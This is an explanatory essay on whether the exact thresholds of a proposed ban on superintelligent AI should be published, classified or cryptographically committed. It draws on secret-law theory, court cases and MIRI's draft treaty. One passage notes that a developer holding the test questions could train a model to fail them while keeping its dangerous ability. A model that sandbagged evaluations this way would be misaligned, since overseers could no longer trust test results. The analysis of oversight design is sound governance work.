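# Publishing or classifying the exact thresholds of an AI prohibition

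## Operative thresholds and the ways to withhold them

Superintelligence usually means an artificial intelligence (AI) that would far outperform every human at nearly every mental task. A growing number of scientists and politicians want the law to forbid anyone from building one. Such a law needs an operative threshold, the exact limit that decides whether an activity is forbidden. This could be an amount of computing power, a score on a test, or an entry on a list of research topics. Governments normally publish their limits because people can hardly obey a rule they cannot read, and critics call binding rules that the public never sees "secret law". But publishing an AI limit might show a would-be builder where the dangerous capability lies, and it might invite companies to build systems that stop just below the limit.

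### Who has asked for a prohibition

The best-known demand is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, as well as strong public support. The statement has more than 71,000 signatures. The early signatories included Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), and the Center for AI Safety counted five Nobel laureates among them in *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

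The statement contains no operative threshold. An earlier letter from the same institute had a loose one. In March 2023 it asked for a pause of at least six months in training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", a threshold that *New Statement Calls for Not Building Superintelligence* presents alongside the newer text. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 omitted the model's training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). So although the letter was public, nobody outside OpenAI could say exactly where its threshold lay.

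Lawmakers have since tried to be more exact. Axios, in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), called Senator Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill he introduced with Representative Greg Casar in September 2026 remains in committee. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that either matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks or can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals who violate the ban would face up to 20 years in prison. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the bill would also pause work on any system whose training takes 10²⁵ operations or more until a new federal department has safety rules in place, and the department's secretary would adjust that figure every year.

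In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, former Defence Secretary Des Browne urged the British government to ban superintelligence in Britain first and then gather a coalition of states. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, has drafted a treaty for the United States and China, and its *Summary* sets out the treaty article by article. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, but left open who would enforce the limits (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*).

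### Five layers of one rule

An AI prohibition has five layers: its purpose, the category it forbids, the operative threshold, the test for whether a system has reached that threshold, and the margin, the point short of the threshold at which officials start to act. Two sides arguing about whether to publish "the threshold" can misunderstand each other if they have different layers in mind.

A prohibited category of AI is usually too loosely defined to enforce without a threshold. *Article II* of a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defines superintelligence as any AI capable of planning and executing the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that capability. The draft therefore presumes that anyone who exceeds its numerical limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so enforcement depends on those limits.

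The Sanders–Casar bill is a good example for distinguishing the layers. It would ban superintelligence and any system with one of six "precursor" traits, the first being the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. In the hypothetical example below, an agency turns that trait into a scored test. The numbers are invented.

| Layer | The rule, fully public | The same rule with only this layer secret |
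|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep humans in control of AI development | The statute prints the tasks and the score and gives no reason for either |
| Forbidden category | Systems that can automate AI research | The statute bans any system that scores 60 on a numbered set of tasks; a classified annex explains which ability the tasks stand for |
| Operative threshold | 60 tasks out of 100 | Everyone can read the tasks; only the agency knows the score that breaks the law |
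| Test | One hundred research tasks, with eight hours for each | The statute prints the score of 60; the agency locks the tasks away |
| Margin | Inspectors arrive at a score of 50 | Everyone knows that 60 is illegal; nobody outside the agency knows that inspectors arrive at 50 |

Each of these arrangements is possible in law, though some would reveal what they are meant to hide. If the test is public, an expert who reads its hundred tasks will soon guess which ability they measure, so the category will not stay secret for long. The test itself is easier to hide, and drafters have already proposed this. Senator Josh Hawley's bill of September 2025, summarised in LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, would have the Department of Energy examine advanced AI systems. The bill has a public threshold of 10²⁶ operations, according to Congress Docket, but provides for classified testing. MIRI's draft likewise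 has public thresholds and keeps the details of model tests secret by default.

OpenAI's proposal has a similar split, for commercial reasons. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the company wants to base its limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and that it published its own models' progress on the measure despite considering it competitively sensitive. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the values come from OpenAI's internal code and that outsiders cannot verify them. A government that adopted such a limit would therefore be publishing a number that only OpenAI could interpret.

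### What a builder could learn from each kind of threshold

How much a published threshold reveals depends on what it measures. A threshold based on training compute reveals the least. Lawmakers like compute because a developer can count it and an inspector can estimate it from the chips and the running time. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts to rate 98 statements about thresholds, and they disagreed most about whether to define any threshold by training compute. Critics usually object that compute is a poor proxy for danger. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an issue brief from an industry body, recommends compute only as a first filter, because better algorithms may let developers reach risky capabilities with less of it.

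A compute figure would give someone who wanted to build the forbidden system only a rough, unreliable estimate of the computation needed. The European Union attaches extra duties to models at 10²⁵ operations, Sanders and Casar would start their pause at the same figure, Hawley would start federal testing at 10²⁶, and MIRI would forbid training above 10²⁴. These rules serve different purposes, so some spread is natural. Still, a hundredfold gap suggests that the drafters are guessing, so a reader can't learn from their figures where the danger begins. A builder would also need the data and the training method, which a compute figure doesn't reveal.

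A limit on the number of chips applies one step earlier than a limit on training compute, which depends on how many chips run and for how long. One bill before the U.S. Congress defines a covered data centre by a capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At full theoretical speed, a site of that size would perform 10²⁵ operations in 28 hours. A builder who reads a chip limit learns mainly which purchases will attract notice. The limit also needs a rule for when scattered chips count as one cluster, and that rule can be more instructive. *Article II* covers chips in the same place, chips with links above 25 gigabits per second between machines, and any chips networked to work together, so a builder can learn from it which loopholes it is meant to close.

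Capability tests differ in how much publishing them would reveal. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an AI system that can provide clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. A threshold in those words is harmless to publish, but the marking scheme is not, because examiners need the correct instructions to judge the system's answers. A perplexity score contains no such instructions, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning.

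A builder could learn the most from lists of forbidden research. MIRI's draft would restrict work on AI training spread across many sites, on more efficient AI chips, and on methods that would "dramatically reduce the computational resources" needed for highly capable general-purpose systems. The last phrase is too general to reveal anything, since every AI company already wants such methods. But officials would have to apply it to particular techniques, and if they published the names, builders would have a list of the methods that experts considered powerful enough to ban. MIRI cites as one precedent the American "born secret" doctrine, under which information about nuclear weapons counts as classified from the moment someone thinks of it.

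### Four degrees of disclosure

A government can publish a rule in full or limit who sees its exact requirements. The least restrictive way to limit access is confidential guidance, in which the authority shares the exact requirements privately with the firms it regulates. Those firms can comply, but their customers, critics and any newcomers to the industry cannot tell whether they do.

Only people with a security clearance may read a classified rule, but it binds others too. It often sits in a classified annex, a closed part of a law or agreement whose existence is public. A company bound by such a rule needs cleared staff, who may have to tell colleagues to stop a project without telling them why. At the last degree of secrecy, even the rule's existence is secret. Such a prohibition cannot deter anyone, since people can't deliberately avoid an offence they have never heard of. It can only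 guide officials, for example by setting the score at which they quietly open a file on a company. That may be workable for the margin, but doing the same with the threshold itself would mean punishing people for breaking a rule they didn't know existed.

How widely a threshold is disclosed affects who can check compliance as well as who can comply. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, the statement with the strongest support was that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds, which averaged 1.56 on a scale from −2 to 2. The researchers add that outside verifiers would probably need to know the thresholds themselves. That counts against rules known only to the agency and the firm. It supports full publication less clearly, because an auditor with security clearance is also an outsider, and the survey did not ask about secrecy.

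To a developer, a vague threshold can look like a secret one. Del Schlangen, in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), objected that the Sanders–Casar bill never defines "recursive self-improvement" and that people could argue over what counts as "greatly" accelerating research. He has a point, but officials have no number to disclose, so declassifying documents would not produce one.

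### Two worries, often run together

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information will harm people or help someone harm them. The genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen is one of his obvious examples, but thresholds fit better under another of his types, the attention hazard. A person who wants to do harm has to search through a huge number of possible routes, most of them useless. Pointing to the few promising ones shortens the search, even if they were all already in the open literature. An official list of forbidden techniques would point to them with a government's authority.

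The other worry is designing to the limit, which means building a product or activity to fall just outside a known threshold. The builder learns how far he may go, but not how to make a dangerous system. A company facing a limit of 10²⁵ operations can stop at 9.9 × 10²⁴ and make up the difference with better data and algorithms, and the result may be as dangerous as the systems the law was meant to cover. The experts in the 2024 survey recognised the general problem, known to economists as Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Their agreement that thresholds are open to this problem averaged 1.20.

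Either problem can occur without the other. If a treaty banned one named training method outright, companies would have little to design up to, but a laboratory in a country outside the treaty would learn which method to try. Publishing the compute limit of 10²⁵ operations reveals almost nothing, since analysts estimated that about 30 models had already passed it by 2025, but companies can still build right up to it. A published test with published tasks may have both problems. A limit far below the dangerous level may have neither to any serious degree. *Article II* describes its chip limit as probably safe for some time yet, and a company that builds right up to a safe limit does no harm. But such a low limit also bans a good deal of harmless work.

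If a threshold is secret because it is an information hazard, it has to be kept from everyone who might build the prohibited system, including foreign laboratories, and one leak defeats the purpose. If the aim is to stop companies from designing to the limit, the threshold has to be kept from the regulated companies, which will probe for it. Suppose the threshold is a score between 0 and 100, and a company can submit models of its choosing and get a yes or no each time. By halving the range with every answer, the company will find the threshold to within one point after seven submissions. An agency can counter this by moving the threshold or limiting submissions. It can also make publishing the number less damaging by adding a catch-all clause, which forbids by purpose or effect whatever the specific limit omits.

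Confusing the two worries would do the most harm with confidential guidance. If a government tells AI companies the exact threshold and hides it from everyone else, it reduces the information hazard, at least from outsiders, but does nothing to prevent designing to the limit, because the companies that would do the designing know the threshold.

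## The debate over secret law

Most of the arguments about secret law grew out of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which included secret rules on surveillance, watch lists and drone strikes. Those rules mainly set out what officials could do to other people. A government would need a stronger justification for hiding an AI threshold, because the threshold would restrict what companies themselves may do.

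### The case for publication

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller made the classic case against secret law in *The Morality of Law* (1964). One of his eight requirements for any system of law is promulgation, which means that officials must make the rules known to the people who have to obey them. Fuller knew that hardly anyone reads statutes, but he argued that publication is worth the trouble even if only one person in a hundred looks the rules up. Goitein (2016) quotes this argument with approval in *The New Era of Secret Law*. That one person can criticise a bad rule and notice when officials ignore a good one. Fuller thought that a ruler who keeps his rules secret has failed to make law at all. However, Manes (2018), in *Secret Law*, cites a passage in which Fuller accepts that a government may sometimes have to bow to "grim necessity" and hide a law.

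Manes counts a text as law if it contains general rules that officials treat as binding, even if it is called a "manual" or "guidance". The law is secret if the public cannot read it, even if Congress, the courts and a few company lawyers with security clearances can. By this definition, exact limits that an agency gives privately to AI companies are secret law.

In a 2015 article, which Just Security's *It’s Time to Come to Terms With Secret Law* summarises, Ohio State University law professor Dakota Rudesill separates secret law from secret fact. He argues that a republic can tolerate far more secrecy about facts because a fact doesn't oblige anyone to do anything. A government could apply this distinction by publishing an AI threshold and withholding the experiments that led officials to choose it. The born-secret doctrine similarly hides nuclear weapons information under a public statute.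 But the distinction fails for a list of forbidden techniques, because each entry is a rule that also discloses the fact that experts think the technique works.

The first objection in Manes is that secret law threatens liberty. People who don't know where a limit lies stay well away from it, so they give up lawful activities. They also cannot argue with an official who tells them they have crossed it. An FBI agent once misread a form and put a Stanford graduate student on the No-Fly List, which bars people from American airspace. The government resisted her lawsuit, and the mistake came to light only at trial, eight years after she sued. If the thresholds of an AI ban were secret, careful companies would be the most likely to stop far short of them, and their careless competitors would gain. Some supporters of a ban might still welcome the caution that secrecy produces.

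Secret law also makes democratic debate harder. The best evidence is the history of section 215 of the PATRIOT Act, which let the FBI demand "tangible things" relevant to an investigation. From 2006 a secret court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, interpreted the section to let the National Security Agency collect the telephone records of practically every American. Civil liberties groups knew the text but not the interpretation. They guessed that the danger lay in library records and campaigned about those for years. Goitein recounts that Congress renewed the law twice before Edward Snowden revealed the collection in 2013. Within weeks, computer scientists worked out that analysts could probably look through the calling histories of millions of people, although only a few thousand numbers were under suspicion. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

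An AI agency with a secret compute limit would lose the same kind of help. Researchers outside government are often the first to know how far algorithmic improvements have reduced the computation needed for a given capability. They could not tell the agency that its limit was out of date if they had never seen it.

The remaining objection is that secret law weakens the separation of powers. Members of Congress who learned of the secret interpretation of section 215 could not describe it to the public or hold open hearings on it. Senators who wanted to warn their colleagues had to use vague hypotheticals, and in 2012 the Senate voted down, by 54 to 37, an amendment that would have made the government disclose the court's significant rulings. A similar measure passed after the leak. The ordinary courts could do little either. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to another surveillance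 law because the plaintiffs could not prove that anyone had spied on them. An AI company ordered to stop training would have less difficulty getting into court, because it would know about the order, but its lawyers would then have to dispute a rule that they might not be allowed to read.

Goitein, writing for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York, tried to count how much secret law exists. One count covers the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind the rest of the executive branch. The office issued at least 135 classified opinions between 1998 and 2013, about a fifth of its total. At least 74 opinions and memoranda from 2002 to 2009, on subjects such as interrogation and intelligence gathering, were still entirely classified in 2016. In 2003, a new head of the office read its secret memos permitting torture and found them so badly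 reasoned that he withdrew them.

She also found that the United States left 807 international agreements unpublished between 2004 and 2014, or 42 percent of those it concluded. She calls all 807 "secret" in her summary, which is probably too strong, because the State Department must supply a copy of an unpublished agreement to anyone who asks, unless the president thinks that disclosure would harm national security. Senate staff estimated in 2009 that only 5 to 15 percent of executive agreements were classified. Congress has also passed 68 statutes over 36 years that appear to give legal force to 94 classified documents, according to Just Security. So a treaty on superintelligence with a classified annex would be unusual mainly because of its subject.

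### The case for secrecy

Manes identifies four reasons people give for keeping law secret. One is that publishing a rule may expose a secret programme. He accepts this reason only if the programme really is secret and the rule would reveal its sensitive part, which general rules seldom do. The worry about information hazards is a form of this reason, so it might justify hiding a list of named training methods, but not a compute limit.

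Another reason for secrecy is paternalism. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh has argued that insiders may hide a good but unpopular law so that a misguided public doesn't destroy it. Officials who believed that only a very low AI limit was safe might be tempted to hide how much harmless research it ruled out. Manes replies that the public seldom reacts as officials fear. When controversial security programmes came to light after 2001, Congress usually approved them with small changes. Officials also say they need privacy to deliberate. That is a reason to keep secret a memo in which an adviser argues for 10²⁴ operations instead of 10²⁵, but not the number they finally choose, because by then they have finished deliberating.

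The reason for secrecy that matters most for AI is to prevent circumvention. The standard examples are the criteria tax officials use to choose whom to audit and the protocols prosecutors use to decide whom to charge. If taxpayers knew that auditors ignored deductions below a certain size, some would claim deductions just below it. A company that designs an AI system to stay just under a compute limit is doing much the same.

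Manes thinks the argument would justify keeping almost any rule secret, since knowing a rule nearly always helps somebody get around it. A criminal could study a police department's policy on the use of force and learn how to resist arrest without provoking force, yet nearly every American department publishes its policy. Smugglers who know that border officers may copy hard drives can leave their laptops at home, and the government still can't keep that power secret. Goitein adds that the statutes on wiretapping have always been public. Officials insisted for years that disclosure would ruin the bulk collection of telephone records. After the leak, Congress replaced it with a narrower programme under public rules, and the administration said the new programme gave it the tools it needed.

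This evidence is weaker than it looks because the officials who praised the new programme had an interest in keeping it. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because a terrorist who learns about telephone surveillance still has to communicate, whereas a company that learns a compute limit can plan its next training run around it.

Manes says that preventing circumvention can justify secrecy only under three conditions, and that even then someone must weigh the benefit against the harm of hiding the law.

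The first condition is that a limit on the activity must be unusually easy to circumvent. A limit on training compute easily meets this condition, because a developer chooses the amount in advance and can stop at any point or look for a method that needs less. Developers can avoid a limit on chips nearly as easily by spreading them over several sites, unless the rule counts the sites together. They have less control over a capability score, because they often cannot predict what a model will be able to do until they have trained it.

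Circumvention must also undermine the government's ability to do its job at all, not just make the work a little harder. Companies that train just below a very low limit do no harm, so a compute threshold can meet this condition only if officials set it close to the dangerous level. A single system just below the threshold could then cause the catastrophe the law was meant to prevent, but a lower public limit would protect people from that system too. Secrecy can itself undermine the ban, because a prohibition relies mostly on developers stopping voluntarily, and an honest company that doesn't know the limit may train past it.

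Finally, knowing the rule must help people circumvent it, which is more likely when the rule is detailed. A company that knows the exact limit on the number of operations can stop just short of it. A ban on "systems that can automate AI research" sets no such limit, so keeping its wording secret would achieve nothing.

The content of a capability test is the rule that best meets all three conditions. A developer with the test questions can train a model to fail them while leaving the dangerous ability intact, and the examiners then learn nothing from the result. Publishing the pass mark does much less damage. The argument from circumvention therefore supports keeping the questions secret, but gives little support to also hiding the score at which a system becomes illegal.

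### Five ways in which secret laws differ

Manes thinks some secret laws are worse than others, and he compares them on five axes: their effects on the public, their novelty, how much detail the government discloses, how long the secrecy lasts, and how few people know the law. The invented agency that bans any AI system scoring 60 out of 100 and sends inspectors at 50 can serve as a test case.

The most important difference between those two scores is their effect on the public. Secrecy is hardest to defend for rules that penalize private conduct. Manes contrasts the rules on whom a drone may kill with the rules for maintaining the drone. A developer could go to prison because of a secret score of 60, while a secret score of 50 leads to an inspection, which is unwelcome but does much less harm to someone who has broken no law.

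The novelty of a secret rule depends on whether a reader of the public law could have guessed it. If a statute lets the FBI demand telephone billing records, nobody is surprised to learn that a secret rule includes mobile phones. The mass collection under section 215, however, surprised nearly everyone. If a statute forbids systems that can automate AI research, an agency would surprise few people by secretly listing a program that designs and runs its own machine-learning experiments, but it would surprise a hospital by listing software that reads X-rays. Novelty counts against secret compute limits, because published proposals range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ operations and nobody could guess which figure an agency had chosen.

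Many disputes over secret law are about how much detail to publish. Governments can usually publish more than they do without revealing anything sensitive, and an AI agency would have several options between silence and full disclosure. It could describe the subjects its test covers and publish a few retired questions. It could announce that all training above 10²⁶ operations is illegal and that it privately reviews some projects below that. For a dangerous technique, it could name the general field and tell a laboratory the specifics only when the laboratory applies for permission to work in that field.

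Temporary secrecy is easier to accept, but Manes warns that officials rarely keep voluntary promises to disclose. Goitein proposes a binding limit of four years, with at most two renewals, so that no law could stay secret for more than twelve years. That is very long for AI, because independent researchers may publish a forbidden technique within months, after which keeping it secret no longer protects anything, and a compute limit can become outdated almost as fast. The Sanders–Casar bill would require officials to revise their compute limit every year, and a decision to keep it secret could expire on the same day.

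Depth measures how few people know of a law. In a deep secret, even the law's existence is hidden. The first congressional briefing on President Bush's warrantless surveillance programme included only four members. In a shallow secret, the public knows that the law exists and may even have agreed to the concealment. Just Security gives the starting date of price controls as a possible example, since shops that knew the date would raise their prices the day before. A classified annex to an AI statute would also be shallow. Confidential guidance is harder to categorise, because hundreds of employees at the regulated companies might know a threshold that no legislator or judge had seen, leaving it without an outside check.

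### Conduct rules and decision rules

Some legal theorists defend a limited kind of secrecy based on whom a rule addresses. In *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules* (1984), Meir Dan-Cohen distinguished conduct rules, which tell the public how to behave, from decision rules, which tell officials how to judge and punish. He imagined a world with "acoustic separation", in which the public and officials are in separate soundproof rooms and each group hears only the rules meant for it.

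Dan-Cohen's best-known example is the defence of duress, which excuses some people who commit crimes under threat. The public, in one soundproof room, hears only the rule against committing the crime. Officials, in another, also hear a rule to acquit a person whom a serious threat forced into it. Because the public hasn't heard of the defence, nobody is tempted by it to give in too easily, and the courts can still be merciful. Dan-Cohen argued that this separation exists to some degree in real societies, since ordinary people know much less than judges about how courts treat offenders. He thought that the law sometimes makes use of this, and that whether it should is a moral question to settle case by case.

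Much of what an AI agency would want to hide consists of decision rules in his sense, such as the score that prompts an inspection, the order in which inspectors visit laboratories, and the size of the fine for a first offence. A developer can obey the law without knowing any of these. Goitein objects that rules for officials affect the public too, because a rule that lets the government read someone's messages also limits that person's privacy. Her point applies strongly to surveillance and more weakly to an agency choosing which data centre to visit first.

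The threshold itself is the hard case. An agency could try to split it in two by publishing a rule against "dangerous AI" and secretly instructing prosecutors to treat a score of 60 as dangerous. The instruction is formally a decision rule, but developers need it to decide what to build, because it is the only thing that separates a legal system from an illegal one. Without it, a developer who tries to obey the public rule may still go to prison. In the duress example, by contrast, anyone who follows the public rule is safe, and the hidden rule can only help the accused.

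Dan-Cohen's scheme allows one version of a secret threshold. The agency could publish a strict limit of 10²⁴ operations and keep secret that it prosecutes only above 10²⁵. A developer who obeyed the published limit would be safe, just as a driver who keeps to the speed limit is safe even if the police ignore drivers who go slightly over it. But officials would have great freedom to choose which developers to punish for training runs between the two figures. The secret also might not last long, because only a few companies train the largest models, and their lawyers would notice if nobody was ever charged below 10²⁵.

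### What the courts have allowed

American courts do not let the government convict a person of breaking a secret criminal law. As Manes explains, the constitutional guarantee of due process requires fair warning of what is a crime. The protection is much weaker when the penalty is only money. An agency can usually satisfy the courts by privately warning a company that its conduct is illegal before fining it. The 20-year prison sentences in the Sanders–Casar bill would therefore require a public threshold, while private warnings might be enough for a system of fines.

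*Gilmore v. Gonzales* (2006) shows how little warning a court may accept when no criminal penalty is involved. In July 2002 John Gilmore, a civil liberties campaigner, tried to fly from California to Washington without showing identification. Airline staff told him government rules required it, though one airline offered to let him board if he agreed to a more thorough search. He refused and sued. The government would not show him the directive, which it classed as sensitive security information, so the appeals court judges read it in private. They ruled against him, saying that the directive carried no criminal penalty and that the staff had told him what he needed to do to fly.

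The judges did not have to decide what would happen if breaking the secret rule were a crime. The case also involved a rule that a clerk could explain in one sentence without revealing its text, which is harder to do with an AI threshold. If an official tells a laboratory that its new model is illegal, the laboratory has fair warning about that model but still doesn't know whether it may build the next one.

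In the *Lumba* case of 2011, a majority of the British Supreme Court held that the Home Office had unlawfully detained two foreign prisoners under an unpublished policy that contradicted its published one. The published policy favoured releasing foreign prisoners at the end of their sentences while the Home Office arranged to deport them. After a scandal over prisoners it had released without considering deportation, the Home Office followed an unpublished policy from April 2006 to September 2008 of detaining nearly all foreign prisoners who had finished their sentences. The court awarded the two detainees only nominal damages because a lawful decision would also have kept them locked up.

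Lord Dyson, who gave the leading judgment, said that the government must publish whatever people need to know about a policy to argue their case before officials decide it. He added that there might be compelling reasons, such as national security, not to publish some policies. The Home Office had no such reason, so the court did not have to decide what would count as one. An AI agency that published a limit of 10²⁵ operations and secretly shut down projects at 10²⁴ would be in much the same position as the Home Office, unless it could convince a judge that national security required the deception. The European Union's highest court also insisted on publication in its 2009 *Heinrich* judgment, which concerned a secret list of articles banned from aircraft.

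American officials have gone further and argued that some people need no warning. In 2010, when the government was planning to kill an American citizen in Yemen whom it accused of plotting terrorist attacks, a lawsuit demanded that it disclose its rules for such killings. Government lawyers replied that a man with an operational role in a terrorist group already knew that he might be killed. The judge dismissed the case without ruling on this argument. It would be less convincing against a software company, whose work looks much the same on either side of an AI threshold.

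### Keeping the line public

A government can discourage people from approaching a limit without hiding it. In 1949 a truck carrying carbon disulphide, a highly flammable liquid, exploded in the Holland Tunnel between New Jersey and New York and injured about 60 people. A federal regulation required drivers of such trucks to avoid tunnels and crowded places "so far as practicable". The trucking company argued that these words were too vague for a criminal case. In *Boyce Motor Lines v. United States* (1952) the Supreme Court disagreed and let the prosecution go ahead. The majority thought it fair that someone who deliberately goes "perilously close" to forbidden conduct should bear the risk of crossing the line. Prosecutors still had to show that a safer route was practicable and that the company knew this or wilfully failed to find out.

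For AI, the reasoning supports a public number combined with a catch-all clause. A law could forbid all training above 10²⁵ operations and also forbid any system, whatever its size, that its developer knows can automate AI research. A company that stopped at 9.9 × 10²⁴ could not assume it was within the law, and it would have little ground to complain of unfairness if its own tests had shown the forbidden ability. The weakness is that experts disagree about what counts as close to superintelligence, whereas the meaning of "tunnel" in *Boyce* was clear. *Boyce* also does not justify a secret threshold, because the trucking company could read the whole regulation before it chose a route.

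Congress took another approach with cash transactions. American banks must report any over $10,000, and that threshold is public. Some customers avoided the reports by splitting a large sum into smaller deposits, which lawyers call structuring. Since 1986, it has been a crime to do this to avoid a report, even if the money was obtained legally.

The Supreme Court soon made the offence hard to prove. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 and arrived with $100,000 in cash. When the casino told him that it would have to report the payment, he went from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each. A jury convicted him, but in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) the Supreme Court overturned the conviction by five votes to four, because the statute punished only "willful" violations and prosecutors had not proved that he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed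 that requirement within the year. Prosecutors now have to prove that a customer knew about the reporting rule and tried to evade it, but not that he knew the evasion was a crime.

An AI law could treat split training runs the same way. Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10²⁴ operations, then hands it to a subsidiary, which adds another 6 × 10²⁴. Each run is below a limit of 10²⁵, but the total is above it. A structuring offence would cover this, and investigators could look for evidence of intent in the company's emails.

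A structuring offence would not cover a company that builds a smaller model. A bank customer who has only $9,900 and deposits all of it commits no offence, even if he knows the rule. Similarly, a developer who uses 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations in total has complied with the law. If the resulting model is still dangerous, the government needs a catch-all clause or a lower limit. A structuring offence can also penalize harmless people. American tax officials seized legally earned money from small businesses that had made frequent deposits below $10,000, and Congress restricted such seizures in 2019.

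### Proving that a secret rule has not changed

If a government keeps a threshold secret, people may fear that officials will change it to suit themselves. Officials could see that a disfavoured company's model had scored 57, lower the secret limit from 60 to 55, and claim that it had always been 55. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues suggested a way to prevent such changes in computerised decisions, including the selection of tax returns for audit, where publishing the rule would help people cheat.

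Their method uses a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope that everyone can see and nobody can open or alter. The agency writes down its rule, r, and picks a long random number, n. It puts both through a hash function, H, a standard calculation that turns any text into a short string of characters, and it publishes the result:

c = H(r, n)

Nobody can work backwards from c to the rule. Nor can the agency find a different rule and random number that produce the same c, at least with any computer that now exists. When the agency later reveals r and n, anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the result matches the string it published at the start. Without the random number, an outsider who knew that the threshold was a whole number from 0 to 100 could put all 101 possible rules through the function and see which one matched.

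The agency could also use a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical technique for proving that a statement is true while disclosing nothing else, to show that it had applied the rule correctly. It would prove that the committed rule gives the answer "forbidden" when applied to a model's score. A company could check the proof without learning whether the threshold was 60 or 55.

None of this gives a developer fair warning, which was Fuller's main concern. A company can verify afterwards that the threshold was 60 when it trained its model, but it could not have used that fact to stay within the law. A commitment also does not show whether 60 was a sensible choice, and outside experts cannot criticise the rule until the agency reveals it. Someone must also make the agency reveal it, because a commitment proves very little if its contents are never disclosed.

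An agency could also cheat by publishing commitments to a hundred different thresholds and later opening whichever one suited it, so the law would have to allow only one commitment at a time. The proof takes the model's score as given, so it would confirm that the examiners had applied the right threshold even if they had marked the test badly or invented the result.

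## Compute and research limits in a draft treaty against superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a model treaty that includes all its thresholds. Four researchers on MIRI's technical governance team published it in November 2025. It has fifteen articles, and the United States and China would sign it first, with other countries joining later. The researchers concede that neither government wants such a treaty yet. They also explain how they chose the thresholds, so a reader can work out what publishing them would reveal.

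### Three limits on training

The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need permission, and smaller ones need none. A separate limit of 10²³ operations applies to post-training, the further training of a model after its main run. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and anyone can download many of them. A treaty could not take back downloaded copies, but it could stop people from improving them much.

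A developer who wants to train in the monitored range must first show the Coalition Technical Body, an agency the treaty would create, the code, the data and an estimate of how many operations the run will take. Inspectors from the United States and China, both on site, must then approve the run in writing. They check that the developer uses only techniques on an approved list. The agency can ask for copies of the half-trained model and pause the work if the copies look worrying.

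The agency can also propose new limits. In an emergency its director-general can change them at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both governments agree to it. Most of the experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed would not like this arrangement, because they generally thought that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone.

### Why 10²⁴

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what AI systems can do than how much computation goes into them. But developers can estimate compute before training, while a model's abilities become clear only afterward, when a dangerous model might be impossible to contain. Compute also roughly tracks both capability and cost, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, which adapts a list from *Training Compute Thresholds* by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025).

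Drafters still have to pick a number, but "How high is too high? Unfortunately, nobody knows," MIRI writes. AI companies use scaling laws to forecast, from training compute, how accurately a model will predict text it hasn't seen. These forecasts don't help much here, because nobody has a reliable way to convert prediction accuracy into an ability such as automating AI research. They also assume that algorithms and data stay the same, but both are improving quickly. MIRI therefore calls its limit a gamble that 10²⁴ operations will not be enough to train a superintelligence with the methods available when the treaty starts. It compares the situation to driving in fog, where a driver who knows there is a cliff somewhere ahead ought to brake.

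The drafters based the limits on existing models that seem safe. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and they set the ban a little below that, at 10²⁴. A training run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. They set the monitoring threshold at 10²² because hobbyists are unlikely to cross it by accident. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need a week to reach 10²² and two years to reach 10²⁴.

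The ban also has to allow for progress before the treaty takes effect, which the drafters imagined would be in one or two years. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations two years from now would produce a model as capable as one that takes 9 × 10²⁴ today. In a December 2025 blog post, MIRI argued that the compute needed to catch up with existing models might fall by as much as sixtyfold a year. If so, after one year a run at the limit would be equivalent to one of 6 × 10²⁵ today, and the safety margin would be gone. Scher and colleagues have not lowered the limit since, and kept both 10²² and 10²⁴ in the version they published in conference proceedings in 2026.

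### What the number would reveal

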